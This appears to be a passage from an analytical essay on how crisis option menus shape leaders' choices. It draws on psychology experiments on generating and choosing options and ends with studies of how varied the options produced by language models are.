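The accounts differ on whether the lowest option was 10,000 more troops or none. If it was none, and staying at the current level counts as a separate kind of option, the menu has an effective number of 1.8. If it was 10,000, all three options were troop increases and the effective number is 1. An option of 25,000 would have given Obama a more convenient size of increase, but not a different kind of option. According to Bob Woodward's account in Outside the Beltway's *Woodward*, Obama wanted a way to limit American involvement and get out. He had spent two months asking for a range of options, and he later told aides that the military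 had been "really cooking this thing in the direction they wanted".

Obama noticed that he was being steered and had time to resist. By November he was considering four options, and PBS (2009) reported that the Pentagon preferred the one that would send 34,000 troops. On 1 December he announced 30,000, a number that fell between the options on the original menu. A president with two days to decide would have found it harder to reject the first menu and ask for another.

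### Different enough to pass

American military planners have rules that should prevent such menus. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Planning* requires the major commands to give the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs multiple feasible options. Under joint doctrine, planners also check that each course of action is adequate for the mission, feasible with the available forces and time, acceptable in its costs and risks, complete, and distinguishable from the others.

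Two courses of action are distinguishable if they are sufficiently different. They may differ in the mechanism by which they accomplish the mission, which comes close to what a kind of option means here. They may also differ in where the main effort goes, whether the attacks are simultaneous or sequential, how the commander organises the forces, or how he uses the reserves. A strike on missile sites and a strike on every military target in Cuba need different forces and a different sequence of attacks, so a planner could reasonably call them distinguishable, although both work by bombing.

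The order in which military planners work also limits how much their options vary. In the U.S. Army War College's *AY23 Campaign Planning Handbook*, planners analyse the mission first, then develop courses of action, test them in wargames, compare them, and submit one for approval. Every course has to accomplish the mission, so if the mission is to destroy the missiles, an offer to trade them away is rejected as inadequate before anyone considers whether it is distinguishable from the other courses. A command's staff has good reason to work this way, since it plans for military forces and can't offer another government a deal. But it becomes a problem when a president treats the command's menu as the whole range of choices.

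### How many good actions people think of

Even advisers with no policy to push may miss most of the good options. In *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (1983), the psychologist Charles Gettys summarises six years of experiments at the University of Oklahoma, funded by the US Navy's research office. His main test problem was the campus parking shortage. Students played representatives on the parking committee and listed every action they could think of, with no time limit. Gettys and his colleagues pooled the answers, sorted them into broad strategies and variations, and had other people rate how useful each action would be.

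The typical student listed about 11 actions, two or three of them good enough to consider seriously. The pool contained at least 25 actions that good. Nearly two thirds of the students suggested a high-rise car park, an idea the student newspaper was covering at the time. Only 7 per cent suggested improving the trolley and bus services, the highest-rated action.

Offering money did not help much. In a second experiment, some students could earn up to a dollar for each action, depending on its quality, and others earned 50 cents for any action, but neither group did significantly better than students who got no bonus. Students also underestimated how much they had missed. Across the experiments, they typically guessed that between two and five good actions remained, when there were more than 20. Gettys thinks people miss actions and underestimate how many they missed for the same reason, because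 they check whether a list is complete by repeating the memory search that failed to find the missing actions.

By the break-even calculation given earlier, people with a 7 per cent chance of finding the best option alone would gain from almost any independent list. With a crowding out of 0.6, the list needs a coverage of only about 0.04. Presidential advisers are surely better at foreign policy than students are at the parking problem, but it's hard to say by how much. In *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, Engelmann and Gettys (1983) asked 12 graduate psychology students how their department could keep attracting talented students, a subject they knew well. The students listed an average of 26 distinct actions each. The weakest still covered four of the broad strategies and the strongest covered five, so they differed much more in how many variations they listed than in how many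 strategies they covered.

Knowledge of the subject may not explain this success. The same graduate students also beat undergraduates on a problem where their expertise was little help, and they scored about twice as high on a test of divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different answers to an open question. In earlier experiments on a related task, listing possible explanations for a set of facts, car mechanics and curriculum advisers had done almost as badly as people without their training. A government that wants wide menus might therefore benefit from choosing some of its option writers for this ability as well as for their knowledge of the region.

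Discussion did not widen the search much either. Pairs of students who discussed the parking problem did no better, statistically, than one student alone, and they did worse than two students who worked apart and then combined their lists. In another condition, each student saw a partner's ideas on a screen as the partner typed them, but believed they came from an experimental AI program. These pairs wrote 41 per cent more actions than pairs working apart. About two thirds of the gain consisted of minor elaborations of the partner's ideas, and the average quality of the actions did not rise. Because the ideas came from another undergraduate, the experiment does not show what a real AI would contribute, but it does show people responding to suggestions mostly by adding variations.

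Gettys and his colleagues also gave students hints. Those who read a general strategy could usually think of ways to carry it out, but those who read one specific action rarely worked out the strategy behind it or found related actions. If advisers respond the same way, a menu that explains the strategy behind each option may prompt more new ideas than one that lists only specific actions.

### Decisions with a single option

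Managers often develop only one option. Nutt (1999), in *Surprising but true*, examined 356 decisions by organisations in the United States and Canada, from hospitals to car makers, by interviewing participants and following each decision for two years. Managers developed more than one option in fewer than a fifth of the decisions. Those decisions succeeded 70 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the rest. *Rethinking out of the box*, from the Swiss business school IMD, gives a slightly different version of Nutt's research, in which managers considered only one alternative in seven cases out of ten.

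Managers most often began with an idea that somebody had brought them. The head of an air-conditioning company accepted an offer to develop a solar heat pump and never asked for another way to heat and cool houses efficiently. His staff then spent eight years failing to build one essential part. Nutt also found that managers who began by diagnosing a problem tended to look only for remedies to that problem, and 55 per cent of their decisions lasted two years. The figure was 70 per cent when managers began by stating the result they wanted, which left their staff freer to look elsewhere.

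These figures measure whether an organisation was still using a decision, not whether the decision was wise. A bad policy can survive for two years, and in a crisis a decision may be irreversible after an hour. Managers with more time, more money or less opposition may also be more likely to explore several options and to get their decision accepted. So the gap between 56 and 70 per cent doesn't measure the benefit of adding an option, though it does suggest that considering several options seldom ruined a decision.

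### Does a better process bring a better outcome?

Herek, Janis and Huth (1987), in *Decision Making during International Crises*, tested whether defective decision making was associated with worse outcomes in 19 crises that American presidents faced between 1945 and 1975. They used historical accounts to score each crisis for seven symptoms of defective decision making. Two of these, leaving out important alternatives and failing to reconsider alternatives that the group had rejected early, directly concern the menu. The others are neglecting some of the objectives, ignoring the risks of the preferred choice, searching poorly for information, handling it with bias, and failing to plan for setbacks. Outside experts rated how each crisis turned out. Crises with more symptoms tended to end worse for American interests and were more likely to increase international conflict.

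David Welch, a historian of the missile crisis, objected to both the evidence and the criteria. In *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered* (1989), he re-examined the missile crisis, the best documented of the 19, and argued that newly available evidence showed that the sources behind its score were incomplete. Herek, Janis and Huth replied in *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1989).

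Changing one score in 19 need not destroy the overall pattern, but Welch's objection is still serious. Historians know less about the other 18 crises, so those scores may rest on even weaker accounts. The scoring may also be circular, because anyone who scores a famous crisis knows how it ended, and a good ending can make the process look careful. Irving Janis had developed the theory of groupthink, in which a close-knit group's wish to agree suppresses doubts. According to Esser's *Alive and well after 25 years*, Janis had already classed the missile crisis as free of groupthink in 1972, fifteen years before the scoring study.

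Later research gives the link some support. *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making* (Schafer and Crichlow, 2002) coded 31 decisions from 1975 to 1993 and asked 21 foreign policy experts to judge the outcomes. How a group was organised and how well it processed information both predicted the outcomes, while the situation it faced mattered very little. Hindsight may still have influenced the coding, since the coders worked from published case studies. The link did not appear in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations* (Choi and Kim, 1999), which studied 30 business teams facing impending crises. Symptoms of defective decision making did not significantly predict how well the teams performed, and one group of groupthink symptoms was even associated with better performance.

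None of these studies isolates the effect of the number or variety of options. They make it plausible that a careless search for alternatives does harm, but a government could correct that fault and still have the other five symptoms.

### Making advisers argue for different options

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy* (1972), the political scientist Alexander George proposed widening the menu by having advisers who favour rival options argue for them in front of the president, rather than relying on any one author. He didn't expect ordinary rivalry between departments to produce a fair debate. The advocates need roughly equal access to information, staff and the president, and enough time for a real exchange. A custodian of the process, normally the national security adviser, strengthens the weaker side, finds an advocate for a promising option that nobody is defending,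 and avoids pushing a policy of his own.

The Afghan review met only some of these conditions. Vice President Joe Biden argued hard against the larger war, so Obama heard a dissenting view. But McChrystal had a small, hand-picked team of planners working out how many troops each task needed, and anyone who wanted a smaller mission had to argue against their numbers. Under Nixon, Kissinger departed from George's design in a different way, since he screened the options while holding strong views about which one was right.

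Assigning roles may not be enough to widen a menu. In one of the Oklahoma experiments, students read about guerrillas who had seized the French embassy in an invented South American country. Each student played a guerrilla, a hostage or an adviser to the French president, and listed actions that France might take. The roles made little difference, although every "guerrilla" thought of at least one military action and some of the others thought of none. The students were predicting a government's behaviour instead of defending a policy, and they had no special knowledge of their roles. A diplomat and an admiral would have that knowledge, which is a reason to expect more from George's advocates.

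### When the first option is good enough

Evidence from people who make urgent decisions for a living suggests that considering fewer options can be better. In the 1980s the psychologist Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult fires and found that they seldom compared options. A commander recognised the type of fire, thought of an action that usually works on it, and imagined carrying it out. If he saw no serious problem, he gave the order. If he did, he adjusted the action or went on to the next one that came to mind. Klein called this a recognition-primed decision. Stopping to list five options would have given the fire time to spread, and the commander's first idea was often good anyway.

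Klein's commanders could rely on their first idea because they had seen many fires and learned quickly whether their actions worked. In 2009 he and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist much more sceptical of intuition, agreed that intuition deserves trust only where the environment is regular enough to learn and people have had enough practice to learn it. A president may face one or two nuclear crises in a career and rarely finds out what the rejected options would have done. Gettys similarly distinguishes familiar problems, for which people can recall a past solution, from unfamiliar ones, for which they have to work out what is wrong and what might change it.

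On the first morning of the missile crisis, Kennedy settled on a strike on the missile bases, roughly as a fire commander settles on a plan. Unlike a commander, he had no experience of similar crises to draw on, and he changed his mind after two more days of looking at alternatives. Parts of an unprecedented crisis can still be familiar to someone. Thompson had been ambassador in Moscow, and he drew on that experience to advise the group on how the Soviets would react to a blockade. His experience had not been enough to produce the options on the first day, but his advice helped the group choose among them.

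## How does reading a list change what people think of and choose?

Thinking of options and choosing among them are separate steps, and a written list can influence either. A minister who reads five options may never think of a sixth. She may also pick the third because it sits between two extremes, even when the list is complete. Psychologists have studied the two steps in separate experiments, mostly on students and online volunteers.

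### Anchoring is about numbers

In the classic experiment on anchoring in the strict sense, Tversky and Kahneman (1974, *Judgment under Uncertainty*) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate of the percentage. The median estimate was 25 per cent in the group given 10 and 45 per cent in the group given 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

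People can also anchor on their own first steps toward an answer. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, which equals 40,320. The students' median estimate was 512. Students who saw the same numbers in descending order, and so started with larger products, gave a median estimate of 2,250.

Later research confirms the effect but finds it weaker in some settings. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which pools 2,601 results, puts the average difference between high-anchor and low-anchor estimates at 0.825 standard deviations. If estimates follow a bell curve, a typical person who sees a high anchor gives a higher estimate than about 80 per cent of people who see a low one. The effect stays large after correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. It is weaker or absent when the anchor is a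 random number, like the one on the wheel, or when people have an incentive to be accurate. *Anchoring in economics* covers 53 studies of the prices people would pay or accept, and finds a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies reported. The cause of anchoring is disputed. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust too little, but *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) finds no evidence that people adjust in one direction from the anchor.

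Anchoring is at most an analogy for how option lists affect people, because options don't lie on a scale. A person who reads "air strike" and fails to think of a secret trade has no starting value to adjust from.

Anchoring applies to the numbers in a menu, such as 40,000 troops, a 72-hour deadline or an 82 per cent chance of attack. These numbers aren't random, so they resemble the cases where research finds stronger anchoring. But an expert's number also carries information, so a leader who moves towards it may be reasoning well. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues looked for anchoring in numerical legal decisions, which are closer to a leader's work than trivia questions are. Publication bias may inflate the results in that field too.

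### Seeing some items can hide the rest

Experiments on memory come closer to the worry about lists. In a part-list cuing experiment, people study a list of words, do something else for a short time, and then try to recall the words. Some of them get part of the list as a hint, and the researchers compare how many of the other words each group remembers. In 1968 the psychologist Norman Slamecka found that people given half the words as hints remembered fewer of the rest than people given no hints.

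*Deceitful Hints* (Pepe, Moyer and colleagues, 2023) combined 109 samples, totalling 5,605 participants. Hints reduced recall by 0.55 standard deviations in experiments that compared different people and by 0.45 in those that tested the same people with and without hints. A reduction of 0.55 means that about 70 per cent of people without hints remember more than the typical person with them. Neither the number of hints nor the time allowed for recall made a significant difference to the reduction.

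Psychologists have several explanations. The hints may keep coming back to mind and block the other words, or the mind may suppress the words that compete with them. The hints may also disrupt the order in which a person searches her memory. Someone who would have recalled a shopping list aisle by aisle loses her place when she has to read half of it in a random order. This last explanation fits Basden and Basden (1995), who found that much of the lost material returned once they took the hints away.

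Crisis advisers draw on general knowledge, not a list they memorised ten minutes earlier, and the results on how hints affect recall of general knowledge are mixed. Pepe and colleagues describe one experiment in which hints made celebrities' names harder to recall but did not significantly affect recall of the names of American states, and another in which hints did hurt recall of the states. For some subjects, hints helped.

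Two further findings weaken the case against option lists. In one experiment on general knowledge, hints impaired recall only when they came from the same category as the items people were trying to remember. If options behave in the same way, a list of air strikes would make it harder to think of other air strikes, but not of the blockade. The impairment also shrinks as more time passes between study and recall. After half an hour or more, hints sometimes improve recall, perhaps because they remind people of the setting where they learned the material. A diplomat trying to remember a negotiation from ten years ago is more like people tested after a long delay than like Slamecka's participants.

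### Copying the example

Engineers who see an example tend to copy it, including its mistakes. In *Design Fixation* (1991), David Jansson and Steven Smith gave design problems to engineering students and, in one experiment, to professionals. Half of them also saw a sketch of a possible solution. One problem asked for a cheap, spill-proof coffee cup without a straw or mouthpiece, but the example had both. People who saw it were more likely to include the forbidden parts in their own designs. They produced about as many designs as the others, so counting designs would not have revealed the problem.

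The copying resembles how the Oklahoma students responded to a partner's ideas, mostly by elaborating on them. An official who reads "strike the missile sites" may similarly suggest striking at night or with a warning, and feel that he has added to the list.

Telling people to be original may not stop them from copying examples. In *Constraining effects of examples in a creative generation task* (Smith, Ward and Schumacher, 1993), people drew imaginary creatures after seeing examples with four legs, antennae and a tail. Their drawings tended to include those features even when the instructions asked for creatures as different as possible from the examples. A more specific warning can work better. Chrysikou and Weisberg (2005) used problems like Jansson and Smith's and found that people avoided an example's faults when the experimenters told them to avoid the faulty features. But giving such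 a warning requires knowing what is wrong with the example, and in a crisis there may be nobody who knows what is wrong with the listed options.

### Missing branches

Readers could guard against an incomplete list if they noticed that something was missing. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people do notice, using a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. Some participants saw the full diagram, which had six main branches, including the battery, the ignition and the fuel system, and a seventh for "all other problems". Others saw a version with three of the six main branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch they could see.

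People who saw the shorter diagram should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives figures for a version that left out the starting system, the ignition and mischief. People with the full diagram attributed 7.8 per cent of failures to "other". With the three branches missing, that figure should have risen to 46.8 per cent, but it only about doubled. People made roughly a fifth of the correction needed and attributed most of the missing failures to the three causes still listed. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail to start at all.

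Expertise helps, but it is uncertain how much. Slovic and colleagues repeated the test on car mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience and found them almost as insensitive as the students to what the list left out. Richards Heuer of the CIA, who applied the study to intelligence analysts in *Biases in Evaluation of Evidence*, described the mechanics' results more favorably. He wrote that they made half the correction they should have and that non-mechanics did much worse. The first experiment in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* supports Heuer's more favorable account of expertise. People who knew more about the subject were less biased by a shortened list, though they too corrected too little.

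*Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three possible reasons why people underestimate causes left out of a diagram. The missing causes may not come to mind (availability). People may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and so count a flat battery under "ignition" (ambiguity). Or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important (credibility). Credibility would matter most for a list from a source with a good reputation, since readers who trust the source have less reason to look for gaps.

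The fault-tree study is about the causes of a failure, while a leader's option list contains actions. But a leader deciding whether to accept the list must make a similar judgment about how much it leaves out. The Oklahoma students made the same error with actions when they underestimated how many good ones they had missed.

### Ideas that prompt other ideas

Other people's ideas can also help people think of new ones. In *Cognitive stimulation in brainstorming* (2000), Dugosh, Paulus and colleagues had people listen to a recording of ideas while trying to think of their own. Hearing the ideas led them to produce more new ones, provided they paid attention, which the experimenters encouraged by telling them to memorise what they heard. In the break-even calculation, the crowding out *c* was negative. The list then needs no coverage, because it helps people find the best option even when that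 option isn't on it.

Whether the extra ideas are of new kinds depends on the range of ideas people read. Nijstad, Stroebe and Lodewijkx (2002) showed people ideas from either many categories or only a few. Those who saw many categories produced a wider range of ideas, while those who saw only a few went deeper into those categories. A leader shown five possible strikes could therefore think of more strikes, but might think of a new kind of response if the five options were all of different kinds.

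Unusual examples can make people's own ideas more original. Agogué and colleagues (2014) asked people how to drop a hen's egg from ten metres without breaking it. Most people suggest cushioning the egg, protecting it or slowing its fall. Seeing a parachute as an example made their proposals less original, while seeing the example of an eagle trained to catch the egg made them more original. Training an eagle is impractical, but it points to a different way of solving the problem. An odd entry on a list of crisis options might help for the same reason, though a minister may also take it as a sign that the whole list is unserious.

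Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015) reviewed 43 design studies in *Fixation or inspiration?* and found that examples led designers to explore fewer categories of ideas but in more depth. A few uncommon examples worked better than many common ones. Depth helps when the right kind of option is already on the list. In the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, exploring the air strike in more depth would have improved the plan for the strike without adding a different kind of option, such as the blockade.

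### Middles, decoys and defaults

Even a complete list can steer the choice. In the compromise effect, for example, an option gains support because it sits between two extremes. Simonson and Tversky (1992), in *Choice in Context*, offered people two cameras, at about $170 and $240, and half chose each. When they added a third at about $470, 57 per cent chose the $240 camera and 22 per cent chose the cheapest. The staff trick that Kissinger described relies on this effect.

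Whether an option counts as moderate depends on what else is listed. If the list is a diplomatic protest, a blockade and an air strike, the blockade is the moderate choice. If the list is a blockade, an air strike and an invasion, the air strike becomes the moderate choice, although nothing about the strike has changed.

A decoy is an option that almost nobody wants but that makes a similar one look better. In an example from the psychologist Dan Ariely, students could subscribe to *The Economist* online for $59 or in print and online for $125, and 32 per cent chose the more expensive subscription. When he added a print-only subscription for $125, nobody chose it, but the share choosing print and online together rose to 84 per cent. On a crisis menu, a large and clumsy strike could similarly make a smaller and cleaner one look better.

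Decoys may work mainly in tables of numbers. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, found that the decoy effect usually disappeared when people could taste a drink or see a photograph of a hotel room instead of reading a numerical rating. By that reasoning, a list of options written in paragraphs may be fairly safe from decoys. A staff that scores each course of action from 1 to 5 for risk, cost and speed makes its list more like the experiments in which decoys work.

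A default is the option that takes effect if nobody chooses. Johnson and Goldstein (2003) asked people online whether they would be organ donors. When people had to opt in, 42 per cent agreed, and when they were donors unless they opted out, 82 per cent stayed in. Jachimowicz and colleagues (2019) pooled 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, though the effect varied widely between studies. A crisis menu has a default if, for example, the fleet will sail at six o'clock unless the president objects. A recommendation printed at the top is weaker, but it may work similarly if readers take it to be the normal course of action.

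### One menu under two sets of headings

People tend to spread their choices across the categories they see, so the headings on a menu can affect what they choose. This is called partition dependence. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found this effect when people divided money among beneficiaries, spread pleasant experiences over time, and chose from menus. Business students picked different snacks depending on whether the menu listed cookies and crackers under separate headings or under one.

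Suppose a hostile state has put missiles on an island, and an adviser has 60 hours of staff time to divide among six possible responses. The foreign ministry lists the responses under the headings force, pressure and diplomacy. The defence ministry lists them under air, special and naval operations, and puts everything else under "non-military measures". The table shows how many hours each response gets if the adviser divides the time equally among the headings and then equally within each one.

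| Option | Foreign ministry's heading | Hours | Defence ministry's heading | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air strike | Force | 10 | Air operations | 15 |
| Commando raid | Force | 10 | Special operations | 15 |
| Blockade | Pressure | 10 | Naval operations | 15 |
| Sanctions | Pressure | 10 | Non-military measures | 5 |
| UN resolution | Diplomacy | 10 | Non-military measures | 5 |
| Secret trade | Diplomacy | 10 | Non-military measures | 5 |

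Both menus contain the same six options, but the three that need armed forces get 30 hours under the first set of headings and 45 under the second. The secret trade drops from 10 hours to 5. A real adviser would also have her own views. If she thought the trade deserved 20 hours and gave equal weight to her view and the headings, it would get 15 hours under the first set and 12.5 under the second. The headings would still change the time she gave the trade, but by 2.5 hours instead of 5.

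This matches Fox and colleagues' findings that the effect was weaker in people with more relevant experience and in people with stronger preferences. But it has also appeared in experienced human-resources professionals. When experimenters grouped job applicants by a trait such as nationality or university, the professionals chose applicants who varied more on that trait.

Attempts to repeat the research have had mixed results. Li (2022), in *Diversification bias and partition dependence*, repeated three of the original experiments and largely replicated their findings. Zax, Bass and colleagues had 300 participants choose sweets from bowls in three experiments and found no clear effect of how the sweets were grouped.

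Grouping also affects judgments of probability. People asked whether Sunday will be the hottest day next week tend to answer near one half, because it either will or won't be, but they tend to answer near one seventh when asked which day will be hottest. Leaders may therefore judge retaliation by an adversary more likely when a briefing presents it as a yes-or-no question than when it lists five things the adversary might do. *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty* (Ding and Feldman, 2025) repeated such experiments with 603 Americans and mostly confirmed the effect on probabilities, though it was weaker than in the original.

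The evidence is weakest on the final choice of one course of action, where it would matter most to a leader. In the original research, 23 per cent of people accepted a bet when the wording suggested even odds, compared with 11 per cent when it suggested longer odds. Ding and Feldman found no consistent support for that effect on decisions. Headings probably influence the menu more at an earlier stage, when officials decide which options to plan in detail. An option that officials work on for five hours will look less feasible than one they work on for fifteen.

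What people choose can depend on whether they face decisions together or separately, as well as on how the options are grouped. In *Choice Bracketing revisited*, Wong and Feldman (2025) repeated seven studies in which people faced the same choices either together or one at a time, and the arrangement changed what people chose in six of them. A list of options could likewise present Kennedy's blockade alone or together with the steps that were to follow it.

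### Longer menus and weaker nudges

Long lists sometimes lead people to choose badly or refuse to choose. In the best-known experiment, run in a food shop by Iyengar and Lepper (2000), 3 per cent of customers who stopped at a display of 24 jams bought a jar, compared with 30 per cent at a display of six. But Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd (2010), in *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?*, combined 50 experiments and found an average effect close to zero. Chernev, Böckenholt and Goodman (2015) found that large assortments do cause trouble under certain conditions, such as when the options are hard to compare or people don't know what they want. Both conditions are common in a crisis. The average effect is therefore no reason to cut a menu from ten options to three, though ten may still be too many for a tired cabinet.

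Someone writing a list of options can't count on its order and wording to move a choice very far. *The effectiveness of nudging* (Mertens et al., 2022) pooled more than 400 results on choice architecture and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. Maier and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the same data, corrected for publication bias, and got 0.04. The average covers very different techniques, from reminders to defaults, so a few may still work well. Leaving an option out is more dependable, because nobody can choose it unless someone thinks of it.

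### Senior officials under time pressure

Holding high office does not seem to make people less likely to favor the current course. Sheffer and colleagues (2018), in *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, gave decision problems to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel and compared their answers with those of ordinary citizens. The politicians were more inclined to stay with a policy described as the status quo and to persist with a failing one. This is direct evidence about people roughly like the leaders in question, though they were answering a survey in peacetime.

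The conditions of a crisis can strengthen some of these effects and weaken others. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, with 1,968 participants, found that anchors influence people more when they have other things to keep in mind, so the first casualty estimate may have more influence on a leader who is dealing with several problems at once. In experiments by Pettibone (2012), however, time pressure weakened the compromise and decoy effects, apparently because people need time to compare the options with one another. Simonson (1989) found that people were more likely to choose the compromise when they expected to explain their choice to others, and heads of government have to explain almost all of their decisions.

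There is much less evidence about the first step, thinking of options. No experiment found so far has given cabinet-level officials a list of options during a realistic crisis and counted the kinds of option they then failed to raise. The closest experts studied are car mechanics, engineers and personnel managers. Most of the experiments also tested people working alone, whereas a president has advisers, any of whom might think of the missing option.

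A group of advisers protects less against missed options than it seems to if everyone has read the same list. Suppose each adviser has a 7 per cent chance of thinking of an option unaided, as with the improved bus service in the Oklahoma parking problem. If ten advisers think independently, the chance that at least one raises it is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52 per cent. If reading a list that omits the option makes each adviser 60 per cent less likely to think of it, each adviser's chance falls to 2.8 per cent and the group's to about 25 per cent. The 60 per cent is an assumption, since none of these experiments measures how far a list crowds out people's own ideas in a crisis, and the calculation leaves out any new ideas the list might prompt.

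## How varied are the options that language models write?

Ten advisers who separately ask a language model for options may all get much the same list. Variety within a list matters to a leader who sees only one. Variety across repeated requests matters when several officials ask the same model the same question, and variety across models matters when rival agencies use systems from different makers. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

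### How a model writes a list

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next piece, picks one partly at random and adds it to the text. It learns these probabilities from an enormous collection of human writing, so ideas that are common there tend to be likely in its output. *Mean Articulation Machines* (McBride, 2026) attributes both the good and the bad performance of these models to this sensitivity to frequency.

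Developers then train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, which can make those answers less varied. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes this to typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar text. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that raters favour the more likely wording even when two answers are equally correct, and that collecting more ratings does not fix this. It also shows that other kinds of training can leave a model's output less or more varied than the writing it should match, so narrowing is common but not inevitable.

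A made-up example shows how much a modest preference for the familiar can matter. Suppose a model asked for one response to a crisis proposes a strike 60 per cent of the time, a blockade 30 per cent and a trade 10 per cent. Suppose also that training on ratings squares these probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1. The strike rises to 78 per cent, the blockade falls to 20 and the trade to 2. The effective number of options falls from 2.2 to 1.5. If ten officials ask separately, the chance that at least one of them sees the trade falls from 65 per cent to 20 per cent.

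The earlier items in a list also influence the later ones, because the model is continuing a text that includes everything it has written so far. If a list opens with a strike on missile sites and an estimate of sorties, the later items are likely to contain more targets and more sorties.

### Ninety-nine people and ninety-nine sessions

*A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) attributes the sameness of models' ideas to two mechanisms. One is fixation, in which early ideas constrain later ones within a session, as happens with people. The other is the loss of what the paper calls knowledge partitioning. Each person knows a different small part of what humanity knows, so a birdwatcher asked for a fitness product might propose a hiking app that follows bird migrations. A model merges the writing of millions of people into one distribution,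 and every new session starts from that same distribution.

Deng and colleagues tested this on 99 people recruited online and 99 separate sessions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Each person or session proposed ten fitness products, one at a time, with the earlier ideas in view. The researchers excluded people who spent more than a tenth of the session on other screens, because they might have used AI to help.

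Earlier studies mostly measured variety with embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that a computer can score their similarity. Wording can distort these scores. Two people's nearly identical suggestions to eat more fruit scored only 0.37 for similarity, while a model's smart kettlebell and smart jump rope scored 0.71 because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app. Deng and colleagues instead had a language model sort every idea by fitness goal, psychological need and type of product. A portable dumbbell set for holidays, for example, counts as strength, convenience and traditional equipment. The scheme has 9 goals, 9 needs and 10 types, which makes 28 categories and 810 possible combinations. The number of different combinations in a set of ideas is therefore roughly the number of different kinds of option.

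The people's 990 ideas covered 208 combinations and the model's covered 89. Within a single list, however, the model's ideas were as varied as a person's. Both added about one new category per idea, out of a possible three. The model covered fewer combinations overall because its sessions started in the same place. One list from GPT-4o would therefore give a leader almost as much variety as one person's list, but ten officials who each asked for a list would get a much narrower range of options between them than ten who wrote their own.

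Newer models did worse without special instructions. Deng and colleagues repeated the experiment with the 2026 models GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The first ideas from ten people covered 14.3 categories on average, while those from ten sessions covered 8.7 for GPT-4o and 4.2 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Ten identical ideas would cover 3, so GPT-5.6 Sol started each session with almost the same product. Gemini's first ideas covered 9.1 categories, slightly more than GPT-4o's, but each of its lists was narrower than a typical person's.

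### Personas and short titles

Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, barely increased variety. GPT-4o went from 89 combinations to 97, and at an even higher temperature its text was often garbled.

Assigning each session a different persona worked much better. Deng and colleagues drew ordinary personas at random from a public collection of invented people, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding. For comparison, they used 99 well-known figures from the fitness business, including the founders of Peloton and Fitbit. On GPT-4o, the ordinary personas produced more variety, perhaps because the well-known figures tend to appear in the same texts. This advantage was smaller on the newer models.

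Ordinary personas made lists from different sessions differ more, but they made the ideas within each list more alike, because the persona influences every idea in it. To counter this, Deng and colleagues used a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through intermediate steps. The model wrote ten short titles, revised them to be bolder and more different from one another, and then described the ideas in full. People who followed a similar procedure gained nothing from it.

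The table shows how many combinations each approach covered in a pool of up to 990 ideas. People working without special instructions covered 208.

| Instructions to the model | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89 | 68 | 63 |
| Short titles first | 162 | 144 | 135 |
| Famous founders as personas | 164 | 172 | 196 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 198 | 215 |
| Ordinary personas and short titles first | 264 | 263 | 274 |

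The combined method produced more varied ideas than people did on all three models, so a model's default narrowness is a poor guide to what it can produce. Part of the gain may come from a difference in procedure, since the model wrote all ten ideas at once in sessions with short titles and one by one in the others. When Deng and colleagues had it write the ideas one by one in every session, the combined method still came first, but by a smaller margin. The gain also depends on merging the lists from 99 sessions that used 99 personas. An official who opens one session and tells the model to be a retired diplomat may get a narrower list than with no persona.

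### Asking a second model

Liwei Jiang and colleagues reported in *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) that language models repeat themselves and resemble one another, so a second opinion from another company's model often adds little. They asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and described the answers as forming two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver."

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the description. They collected 750 metaphors from 15 newer models and found the river in 80.5 per cent of them, along with many rarer comparisons, such as a sculptor, a pickpocket and a glacier. From their counts, the effective number of options is about 3.6 by the formula used here and 6.2 by a related formula they prefer, which gives more weight to rare entries. For answers that offered just one metaphor,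 their preferred formula gives 1.9. Most of the rare comparisons appeared only when a model offered several metaphors at once, which is mildly encouraging for option lists.

Schaeffer and colleagues also object that Jiang and colleagues had no human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so a crowd of people might do the same. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but did not use them because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

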